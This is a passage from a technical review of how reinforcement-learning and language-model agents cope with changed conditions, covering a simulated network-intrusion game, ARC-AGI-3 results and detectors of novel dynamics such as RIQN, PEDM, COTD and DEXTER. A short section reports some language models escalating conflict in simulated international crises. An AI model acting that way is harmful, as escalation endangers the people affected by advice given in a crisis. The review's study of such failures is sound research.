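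Ondřej and colleagues examined how the DDQN's encoder treated addresses by encoding states of the same network under four address ranges. They plotted the results with UMAP, a method for drawing long lists of numbers as points on a flat map. The points formed a separate cluster for each range. A familiar situation with new addresses was therefore an unfamiliar input to the DDQN, and training had not determined which actions should score highest there. The clusters show that the encoder preserved the addresses, but not that this alone caused the failure. The DDQN also had one output for each complete action, so its outputs may have depended on particular addresses.

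The conceptual agent avoids the problem by design, because $s$ and $g(s)$ produce the same description. Relative coordinates protected Atari agents against a shifted picture in a similar way. In both cases, a person has to decide beforehand which differences don't matter. The description would not guarantee this protection if the company changed which machines can reach one another, and the study did not test such a change.

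### Locating the failure in the sequence of actions

The win rate doesn't show where in the game an agent went wrong, so the researchers also recorded which types of action it chose at each step. If $T_t$ is the set of games still running at step $t$, the share of them in which the agent chose action type $a$ is

$$P(a_t = a) = \frac{1}{|T_t|} \sum_{\tau \in T_t} \mathbb{1}(a_t^{\tau} = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the agent chose $a$ in game $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. A successful intruder has to search before it can take control of machines, and needs control before it can move data, so a good policy shows a progression from one type to the next.

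Random play, the baseline, also shows some progression because the later actions aren't available at first. Its pattern was similar on the familiar and new networks, so any clear difference in another agent's pattern must come from that agent's policy. The DDQN moved slowly from searching to the later stages on the familiar network, but kept searching until near the end of the game on the new one. The conceptual agent kept the right order on both networks but searched for longer than ReAct did, which explains why its wins took more steps.

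The bars for each step in these graphs cover only the games still running, because games leave the sample when the agent wins. If 500 games start and 400 are still running at step 20, the bars for step 20 describe only those 400. For a strong agent, the bars for late steps therefore describe mainly its failures.

A changed pattern of actions does not always mean a lower win rate, either. LLM-BERT mostly searched on the familiar network and made many more attempts to move data on the new one, but it won about half its games on both. An alarm based on action frequencies would have detected the change but would have been little help in judging whether the agent could still win.

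### The costs of the language-model agents

ReAct won 250 of 263 games. In 12 of the 13 losses, it used up its allowance of invalid actions, often by repeating an instruction that the game couldn't accept. Its wins averaged 28 steps and its losses 97, so the losses made up 5 per cent of the games but 15 per cent of the steps. LLM-BERT's losses also involved much more repetition than its wins and averaged 88 steps.

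The ±22 percentage points beside ReAct's 95 per cent win rate is the standard deviation for any agent that wins that often, since each game is either a win or a loss and $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05}$ is about 0.22. The uncertainty in the average over 263 games is only about 1.3 points. Ondřej and colleagues interpret the ±22 points as a sign of instability, but the differences between networks are better evidence of it.

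ReAct prompts a large language model twice per step, so an average game took about 62 calls. MAML's policy, by comparison, is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The researchers rate the resources needed to run ReAct as high and those for the DQN as low, but they did not measure time, energy or money. It is also hard to tell why a language model chose an action, whereas a person can read the conceptual agent's table.

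### Broad pretraining and unfamiliar games

A language model's training data presumably describes thousands of networks with different addresses. ReAct's success therefore shows that pretraining can prepare an agent for a change of addresses, but not that the model can handle something its training data didn't cover. Pretraining isn't sufficient even for a change of addresses, since the DDQN's encoder had also learned from a broad range of text and the agent built on it won no games.

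ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade puzzle games with no instructions, is a harder test of unfamiliar situations. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and it has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people need when they first play. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as they do. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51 per cent at the launch in March 2026.

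ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two models from that spring. The models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on the wrong rules. These misleading associations came from games in the pretraining data. The models also carried mistakes from one level to the next. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did. The second level required the correct rule, and the model never recovered.

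Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with scores under the organisers' standard set-up, which come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date of result (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
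| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from memory. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The alternative set-up for GPT-6 Astra also preserved the model's reasoning between actions and condensed long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these two settings on GPT-5.6. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up leaves out such provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

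Memory matters because a language model's weights stay fixed while it plays. Its policy is $\pi(a \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the record of what it has seen, done and concluded so far. Its behaviour can change as this record grows, but if the software discards part of the record, the model has to work out the same rules again. Zeng and colleagues make the record more useful by having the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against past moves and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games, up from 13 per cent, although the researchers replayed low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

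An agent can also do this with modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records confirmed and rejected rules in files. It uses an open model on a single graphics card and scored 76 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. But many smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of static puzzles, but under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

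By late 2026, the strongest language-model agents could learn games they had never seen, which the frozen agents in the earlier experiments had no means of doing. But in ARC-AGI-3 the agent knows from the start that it has to discover the rules, whereas in the problem Langley posed, the rules change without warning after the agent has come to rely on them. A high ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show how soon an agent would notice such a change, or how often it would suspect one when nothing had changed.

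### Escalation in crisis games

Researchers have also had language models make decisions for countries in simulated international crises, and some models escalated the conflict. This could be dangerous in a military adviser, but it isn't by itself evidence that the models failed because the crises were unfamiliar. A model might escalate just as readily in a crisis much like those in its training data, because of its instructions, the way it was scored or a general tendency to escalate.

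To find out, an experimenter would need a version of the crisis that the model handles well. They could then change one feature, such as how the other side responds to an offer of talks, and compare how often the model escalates before and after the change. Even finding that first version is difficult with a pretrained model, because outsiders rarely know which crises its training data covered.

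## Detecting change from uncertainty and prediction error: RIQN, PEDM and transition tests

Researchers found the failures described so far by deliberately changing the conditions and comparing the agent's scores. An operator in the field doesn't know when conditions will change, so they need a novelty score that can be computed while the agent acts. This score could come from the agent's uncertainty about how much reward to expect, or from the error of a separate network that predicts what the agent will observe next.

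### Uncertainty in the agent's value network

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) proposed taking the novelty score from the network that estimates each action's return. The paper distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as whether the next step on an icy floor will succeed, and more data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it should fall in situations the agent often meets in training and stay high elsewhere.

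To measure epistemic uncertainty, they gave the network ten outputs, or heads, for each action. The heads share the network's inner layers, but each trains on a different random selection of the agent's experience. Where data is plentiful, training pulls the heads towards the same estimate. Elsewhere nothing makes them agree. If $Q_k(s,a)$ is the estimate of head $k$ and $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the average of all $K$ heads, the uncertainty is their variance:

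$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Q_k(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2.$$

Estimates of 9, 10 and 11 from three heads have a variance of 0.67, while estimates of 2, 10 and 18 have a variance of about 43. The researchers compared this method with dropout, which runs a single network several times with random parts switched off and takes the variance of the results.

The agents learned to cross a small grid from the left half to a goal in the right half. The researchers then swapped the two sides to make a mirrored grid. With ten heads, uncertainty fell during training and was always higher in the mirrored grid than in the original. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training, and at some points it was lower in the mirrored grid.

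Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a detector called UBOOD. It raises an alarm when uncertainty exceeds the training average by more than one standard deviation. They tested it on a similar grid and on LunarLander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft, where they moved the landing pad further and further from its usual area. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of novel samples that trigger an alarm):

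$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

On the grid, the versions with several heads scored from 0.67 for the smallest change to 0.96 for a large one. The 0.67 is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that always raised an alarm would score the same if half the samples were novel. The best score on LunarLander was 0.90, for the largest change. The dropout versions scored between 0.02 and 0.74 on the grid and never exceeded 0.48 on LunarLander.

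*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared ensembles with dropout and with DropConnect, which removes random connections instead of whole units. Ensembles also performed best overall here. The benchmark changed the gravity, masses and lengths in two balancing tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the image in Pong. It tested the detectors only on versions in which the trained agent failed.

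The ensemble's lead was uneven. When the pole in CartPole was four times its usual length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993 and DropConnect's was 0.987. Over five training runs, they averaged 0.883 and 0.880, although the ensemble's results varied less. In Pong, the ensemble detected motion blur much better, with a best score of 0.91 against 0.71, but the two methods were close on heavy random noise. On Pendulum, dropout did best, averaging 0.68 for a heavier pole, while the ensemble reached about 0.60 on its better variant. This comparison is loose because the paper lists different changes for different methods.

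### When value uncertainty is misleading

An agent can be uncertain about a familiar situation because it leads to an unfamiliar one. The value of a state includes the value of what follows:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right].$$

Suppose a familiar corridor leads to a room the agent has hardly explored. The heads agree on every reward in the corridor, but their estimates for the room have a standard deviation of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their estimates five steps before the room still have a standard deviation of about 5.9. A detector that relies on this disagreement could raise an alarm in the corridor, although nothing unusual has happened there. The alarm might be useful, but it doesn't show that the environment has changed.

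The opposite error, missing a real change, is more serious. In the locked-door example, the agent has carried the yellow key to the door thousands of times, so all its heads predict a high value for using it. If someone changes the lock, the agent still reaches the same door with the same key, and the heads' predictions still agree, because their agreement depends on how much the agent has practised and not on whether the old rules still hold.

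Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, described both cases and tested UBOOD on each. In an unchanged environment, it was good at recognising states the agent had rarely visited, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88 on four tasks. When the researchers changed physical properties such as gravity or mass, its AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.67. The lowest figure, for a four-legged robot called Ant, was worse than guessing. To detect a change in the rules, a detector has to compare what happened with what would have been expected under the original rules.

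### RIQN: predicting the next observation

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) uses a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) to detect change. The network is "recurrent" because it has a memory of earlier steps. It predicts a range of possible next observations from the earlier ones, and the novelty score is the distance between these predictions and what the agent then observes.

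A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. If a cart's next speed is below 3 in nine cases out of ten, its 0.9 quantile is 3. A network can learn the quantile for a share $\tau$ from an asymmetric penalty on its error $u$, the observed value minus the predicted one:

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (\tau - 1)u & \text{if } u < 0.\end{cases}$$

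For $\tau = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.9 for a prediction that is 1 too low and only 0.1 for one that is 1 too high, so the average penalty is lowest when nine tenths of the outcomes lie below the prediction. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used this principle to learn the whole distribution of returns, with $\tau$ as an input to the network. Feeding in a random $\tau$ between 0 and 1 produces a random sample from the learned distribution.

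Danesh and Fern applied the method to observations, with a slightly smoothed penalty. They trained a separate network for each feature, such as the cart's position or the pole's angle, and built an ensemble of five such models. Each model produces eight samples, which makes 40 predictions per feature. The novelty score adds the absolute errors over all features and averages over the samples:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\sum_j \left|f_{t,j} - \hat{f}^{(i)}_{t,j}\right|,$$

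where $f_{t,j}$ is the observed value of feature $j$ and $\hat{f}^{(i)}_{t,j}$ is sample $i$ of its prediction.

Ordinary randomness also raises this score. On an icy floor, a step might move the agent one square with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise leave it in place. A perfect model would predict a move of one square in four out of five samples and no move in the rest, so the average error would be 0.2 for a successful step and 0.8 for a slip. A detector that raised an alarm at 0.5 would treat every slip as a novelty.

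### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Danesh and Fern combined the scores over time with the cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. In the notation of Mittag and colleagues, the running total $g_t$ starts at 0 and changes at each step according to

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the current error, $\nu$ is the average error in normal conditions, and $k$ is the slack, an allowance for ordinary variation. Errors above $\nu + k$ raise the total and smaller ones lower it, but never below 0. This limit stops a long run of good predictions from pushing the total so low that it delays a later alarm.

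Suppose the error normally averages 1, the slack is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 4. At step 4, a lasting change raises the error to 2.5.

| Step | Error | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 1.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0 + 1.7 − 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.6 − 1.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 + 2.5 − 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 + 2.5 − 1.5 | 2 |
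| 6 | 2.5 | 2 + 2.5 − 1.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3 + 2.5 − 1.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4 + 2.5 − 1.5 | 5, alarm |

The detection delay is four steps. If the error had been 2.5 only once, the total would have risen to 1 and returned to 0 after two normal steps. Many brief glitches therefore don't trigger an alarm, although a single error above 5.5 would. CUSUM can also miss a small but lasting change. If the error rises permanently from 1 to 1.4, the total stays at 0 because the increase is smaller than the slack.

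### How well RIQN detected changes

Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on seven simulated control tasks. For each task, they recorded 10,000 normal runs for training and 1,000 runs for each type of change, with the change starting at a random step. Half the changes affected the sensors, through noise, drift, faulty calibration or failure. The other half affected the dynamics, through wind, different gravity or altered parts such as a longer pole or a weaker engine. They avoided changes that made the agent fall or crash at once, since these would be trivial to detect.

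The table gives RIQN's results when it predicted one step ahead. The delay and false positive rate are for changed dynamics.

| Task | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, changed dynamics | Average delay (steps) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 9% |
| CartPole | 0.98 | 0.84 | 3.6 | 16% |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.82 | 6.7 | 8% |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.78 | 2.6 | 7% |
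| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.84 | 5.2 | 12% |
| Walker2D | 0.74 | 0.87 | 4.4 | 11% |

Changes in dynamics were harder to detect than sensor faults in every task except Walker2D. They also generally hurt the agents more. On LunarLander, altered engines cut the average reward from 214 to 81, while the worst sensor fault cut it to 124.

The delays are short, but with such high false positive rates, some of the quick alarms could be coincidence. Danesh and Fern say these rates are too high for practical use and need to fall by orders of magnitude.

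In their experiments, removing the recurrent memory lowered the average AUROC on Acrobot from 0.89 to 0.78, even though the network still received a window of recent observations. Using five models instead of one raised the average on Walker2D from 0.78 to 0.85. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, which has a tiny effect on any single step. But the detector then had to wait that long before it could compare the prediction with the outcome.

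### PEDM: including the agent's action

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, gave their predictor the agent's action as well as the current state. If a robot arm turns left after a command to turn right, its old and new positions may both be familiar, so the error can be detected only by comparing the movement with the command. RIQN is not given the action and must infer the likely one from past observations.

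Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), uses five neural networks. Each predicts a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for every feature of the next state, which together describe a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution. For one feature, training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but adds to the first term, so the network learns to predict a wide range only where outcomes vary. Each network trains on a different random selection of the data. The variance each network predicts represents randomness in the world, and differences between the networks' predictions represent a lack of data.

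At each step, every network produces 200 possible next states. PEDM compares all 1,000 with what actually happened and keeps the smallest error:

$$z_t = \min_{b,k}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,j} - s_{t+1,j}\right)^2,$$

where $b$ numbers the networks, $k$ numbers the samples and $d$ is the number of features. One good prediction is enough for the transition to count as normal. On the icy floor, some samples would lie close to a successful step and others close to a slip, so both outcomes would get a low score. Taking the minimum worked better in the researchers' tests than the mean, median or maximum.

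The researchers tested PEDM on CartPole, on HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot) and on two robot arms, Pusher and Reacher. The agents were already trained, and PEDM learned from 45 normal episodes of each task. At a random moment, they changed the mass of the robot's body, altered the agent's actions or applied an outside force. Minor changes were about 1 per cent of the original values, and severe ones were up to 100 per cent. The table gives the average AUROC. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a transition, including the action, lies from the closest ones in the normal data.

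| Task | PEDM, minor changes | PEDM, severe changes | Nearest neighbours, severe changes | RIQN, severe changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

PEDM matched or beat every other method on severe changes. RIQN did much worse than in its original tests, and Haider and colleagues report that they couldn't reproduce its published results on the earlier benchmark either. On that benchmark's sensor faults, PEDM roughly matched RIQN's published results, but it was weak on slow drift.

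PEDM performed close to chance on minor changes. Haider and colleagues considered this acceptable because the agents' rewards fell by no more than 1 per cent. In CartPole, the agent corrected for severe changes so well that its reward fell by only 2 per cent, but PEDM still detected them. A detector that relied on reward would have had little evidence of these changes.

Several of the other methods scored well below 0.5 on minor changes, meaning they gave normal steps higher anomaly scores than changed ones. Each CartPole episode begins with a short movement before the pole settles. These opening states are rare, so methods that flag rare states gave them high anomaly scores, while the minor changes came during the common, stable phase. PEDM could predict the opening movement and was much less affected.

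The researchers also tried using the variance of PEDM's samples as the score, which requires no comparison with the actual outcome. The AUROC fell to 0.49 on CartPole and 0.48 on Reacher. They suspect that the five networks often made the same wrong prediction with high confidence. The heads of a value network might similarly all overestimate the value of a key that no longer works.

In a master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chobanov (2023) points out that PEDM has no memory and assumes that random outcomes follow a Gaussian distribution. Without memory, it can't use earlier observations to filter out sensor noise. The Gaussian assumption can also make it miss changes. On the icy floor, the agent moves either one square or none, but a single Gaussian that covers both outcomes also covers half a square. If the floor changed so that the agent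 began to stop halfway, PEDM might treat this as normal.

### Choosing a threshold

Haider and colleagues set PEDM's threshold using five held-back normal episodes of each task, and compared three rules for doing so. The table gives each rule's F1 scores for severe changes.

| Threshold | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normal score | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
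| Highest normal score | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 times the highest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Setting the threshold at the highest normal score worked best on three tasks but badly on HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so five of them give 5,000 normal scores, while five Reacher episodes give 750. A larger collection is more likely to contain an extreme value. If all normal scores come from the same process and their order carries no information, the chance that a new normal score exceeds all $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$. This is about 0.13 per cent for Reacher and 0.02 per cent for HalfCheetah. Under this rule, collecting more normal data makes the detector less sensitive.

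Mittag and colleagues used the same rule when they tested PEDM on LunarLander. Although PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors they compared, its alarm came an average of 272 steps after the change, out of a possible 334. Its scores after the change were usually higher than normal scores from the same point in an episode, but often stayed below the highest score in the calibration data.

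UBOOD's threshold, the mean plus one standard deviation, has the opposite problem, because about 16 per cent of normal scores exceed it if they follow a Gaussian distribution. Chobanov notes that such rules suit roughly Gaussian scores, while the maximum works best when the scores have no long upper tail. The thesis proposes looking at the shape of the distribution instead. If normal errors cluster around 1 and around 10, for example, an error of 5 is suspicious even though it is far below the maximum.

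A more common solution is to set the threshold at a percentile of the normal scores, as Nasvytis and colleagues did with their limit of 1 per cent of normal episodes. More data then makes the threshold more accurate without steadily raising it.

### Prashant and colleagues' transition test

Prashant and colleagues tried to provide a guarantee for detection. They use the term OOD execution for an agent acting outside the conditions it learned, and they distinguish two kinds. In the state-based kind, the agent reaches a state that it rarely met in training or one whose outcome is inherently unpredictable. In the environment-based kind, the transition probabilities differ from those in training.

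A single transition can't reveal a whole probability distribution, so their condition compares the new state with the average outcome expected from training. If $T_t$ is the transition function in training and $\pi(s)$ is the agent's action, a transition from $s$ to $s'$ is out-of-distribution when

$$P\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_t}[\,s' \mid s, \pi(s)\,] \ne s'\right) > \delta.$$

Taken literally, this definition would flag almost every transition in a continuous world, because a robot's next position is hardly ever exactly the average. The working detector instead measures the size of an error. In random environments, the definition would also flag familiar transitions. For example, an icy floor with a highly unpredictable outcome would count as out-of-distribution even if the agent had crossed it thousands of times.

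The detector, COTD, consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the new state into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, using the previous state as context. They train only on normal transitions, so they should reconstruct common ones accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. The researchers then run the agent for more steps in the training environment, sort the reconstruction errors, and take a threshold from the sorted list. During deployment, COTD raises an alarm only if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold.

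This procedure adapts conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by rank without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a detector has 999 errors from normal transitions, and a new normal transition produces one more. If all 1,000 come from the same process and their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds the 990th-smallest calibration error only if it ranks among the top ten, which has a probability of 1 per cent. In general, for $n$ calibration errors without ties and a threshold at the $k$th smallest,

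$$P(r_{\text{new}} > r_{(k)}) = \frac{n + 1 - k}{n + 1}.$$

This limits false alarms, but Prashant and colleagues say their guarantee applies to the true positive rate, the share of out-of-distribution transitions that the detector catches. They set the threshold at the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the sorted list and state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1 - \delta$. But the list contains only errors from the training environment, so $1 - \delta$ is the share of normal errors above the threshold. The detector is guaranteed to catch at least that share of novel transitions only if they exceed the threshold at least as often as normal ones do.

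Even then, the guarantee comes with many false alarms. With one autoencoder and $\delta = 0.05$, the detector would catch at least 95 per cent of novel transitions but also raise a false alarm on about 95 per cent of normal ones. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and uses five autoencoders to reduce false alarms. But requiring all five errors to pass the threshold can also reduce detection, so the 95 per cent detection rate is no longer guaranteed. The procedure is more useful for limiting false alarms. Setting $\delta$ to 0.99 keeps them to about 1 per cent of normal transitions.

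That limit is also conditional, because Prashant and colleagues assume a calibration set that is large and representative of training. Neighbouring steps in an episode resemble each other, so a thousand steps from one episode contain less information than a thousand from separate episodes. The limit also applies only to the average false-alarm rate over all transitions. If an agent spends 1 per cent of its time taking off, a detector could raise a false alarm on every take-off step and none elsewhere, and still meet a 1 per cent limit.

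The researchers tested COTD on four tasks. For each task, they ran 1,000 episodes in the unchanged environment and 1,000 with changed dynamics. They disturbed the agent's actions in half of the changed episodes and randomized physical properties in the other half. For rare states, they chose ones that they knew the agent seldom visited and that had unpredictable outcomes, such as states with very high speeds. The table gives the AUROC. DEXTER is a detector that looks for unusual patterns over time.

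| Task | COTD, rare states | COTD, changed dynamics | PEDM, changed dynamics | DEXTER, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Ant | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Pendulum | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CartPole | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

COTD had the highest average for changed dynamics on all four tasks, although its lead was clear only on LunarLander. DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions on the other three tasks. PEDM's AUROC on CartPole was 0.69 here but 0.96 in the severe tests of Haider and colleagues, probably in part because random values can be close to the original ones. The experiments don't test the guarantee, since AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold and the paper doesn't report how often COTD detected a change at a chosen $\delta$.

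### Why limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed novelties

An operator can limit false alarms by choosing a threshold $c$ so that normal scores rarely exceed it:

$$P_{\text{normal}}(z > c) \le \alpha.$$

The share of novel steps that the detector misses is $P_{\text{novel}}(z \le c)$. It depends on how the novelty affects the scores, and normal data contains no information about that.

Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives false positives on 1 per cent of normal steps. At that threshold, the detector catches about 75 per cent of changed steps if a novelty raises every score by 3, but only 9 per cent if it raises them by 1.

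If the novelty doesn't affect the scores, the detector misses 99 per cent of changed steps and flags the other 1 per cent only by chance. This happens with the harmless lava in the grid room if the agent never steps on it.

Developers would need examples of the changes they expect, or an assumption about how much any important change must raise the score, to put a limit on missed novelties. A test with doubled gravity can show how often a detector catches that change, but not how often it would catch a worn joint. A method such as CUSUM can detect a small rise in the score by adding up evidence over many steps, provided the rise is larger than the slack. But it may miss a change that shows only in the order of events, such as correlated noise.

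## Detecting disturbances that only show over time: DEXTER and DEEDEE

Correlated noise can consist of ordinary values in an unusual order. Suppose a distance sensor makes errors of 0.8, −1.1, 0.3, −0.5, 1.2 and −0.7 centimetres on six successive readings. After a fault develops, the same six errors occur in increasing order: −1.1, −0.7, −0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2. A test that examines one reading at a time can't tell the two sequences apart. But the squared change from one error to the next averages 2.5 in the first sequence and only 0.25 in the second.

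In white noise, each error is independent of the others. In first-order autoregressive noise, each error is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one plus a fresh random part:

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

If the fresh part is Gaussian with variance $(1-\phi^2)\sigma^2$, each error has a variance of $\sigma^2$ whatever the value of $\phi$, and single errors have exactly the same distribution as in white noise of that variance. The changes between neighbouring errors do not:

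$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_t - Y_{t-1}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\phi).$$

This is $2\sigma^2$ for white noise and $0.2\sigma^2$ for a correlation of 0.9, a tenth as much.

Correlated errors can do more harm than independent ones because they average out less. If each error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of $0.32\sigma$, but with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive errors it is $0.85\sigma$. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a robot's camera lens, which distorts a series of readings in a similar way. They add that an attacker could deliberately use correlated disturbances, since each step looks harmless.

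### Why prediction error can miss correlation

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that most earlier tests suited detectors based on one-step prediction error, because the disturbances were either constant, such as changed gravity, or independent from step to step. They also criticise detectors that judge each score separately instead of adding up the evidence over time, although Danesh and Fern had already used CUSUM to add it up.

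The simplest case shows why prediction error fails to detect correlated noise. Suppose the true state never changes and a model learns to predict the next reading while the noise is white. The last reading carries no information about the next one, so the best model predicts the same range of values every time. When the noise becomes correlated, readings fall within that range as often as before, and the prediction errors keep the same distribution. A model that always predicted a repeat of the last reading would be even less useful, because its squared errors would shrink to a tenth of their earlier size, and a drop in error doesn't set off an alarm.

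The researchers built three kinds of test around this weakness. In ARTS, the agent receives a single number that is pure noise. ARNO is an observation novelty, in which noise distorts the observations but not the environment. ARNS is a dynamics novelty, in which noise alters the state itself before each transition. Nasvytis and colleagues call detecting either kind of novelty "generalized out-of-distribution detection". They point out that one cause can produce both, as when hail obscures a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery.

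In ARNO and ARNS, the agents had already trained with white noise strong enough to cut their reward by about 1, 25 or 50 per cent. At a random step, the noise became correlated but kept its magnitude, so a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that noise had appeared. In the 1-step version, each error depends on the previous one. In the 2-step version, each error depends on the one two steps earlier, $Y_t = \phi Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$, and neighbouring errors remain independent, so comparing each reading with the last doesn't reveal the change.

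### DEXTER and isolation forests

DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) summarises recent observations instead of making predictions. At each step it takes the last ten observations and treats each dimension, such as the cart's position or the pole's angle, as a separate series. A software library called tsfresh then computes features of each series, including the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between values a given number of steps apart, and measures of frequency and irregularity. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 794 features per dimension.

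An isolation forest, trained only on normal data, scores the features of each dimension. It consists of many random trees. To build a tree, the algorithm takes a sample of normal windows, picks a feature at random and cuts the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It cuts each part again in the same way until every window is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. Unusual windows tend to end up alone after few cuts. If one feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first cut has a 16/19 (84 per cent) chance of separating the 20 from the rest, while isolating the 2 takes at least two cuts.

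A new window passes down every tree, and its score depends on the average number of cuts $\bar{h}$ along its path:

$$\text{score} = 2^{-\bar{h}/c},$$

where $c$ is the average path length expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 windows. A path of average length gives a score of 0.5, and an average of four cuts gives 0.76. *Isolation-based anomaly detection* describes the method as fast and light on memory because it needs no distances or densities and each tree can use a small sample. DEXTER's novelty score is the average over all dimensions.

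A second version, DEXTER+C, adds these scores up with CUSUM. The published procedure is meant to limit false alarms to 1 per cent of normal episodes, but it lets the running total fall below zero when the threshold is set and not when the detector is in use. The total in use is therefore sometimes larger than the one used for calibration and never smaller, so more than 1 per cent of normal episodes could trigger an alarm.

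### Results on correlated noise

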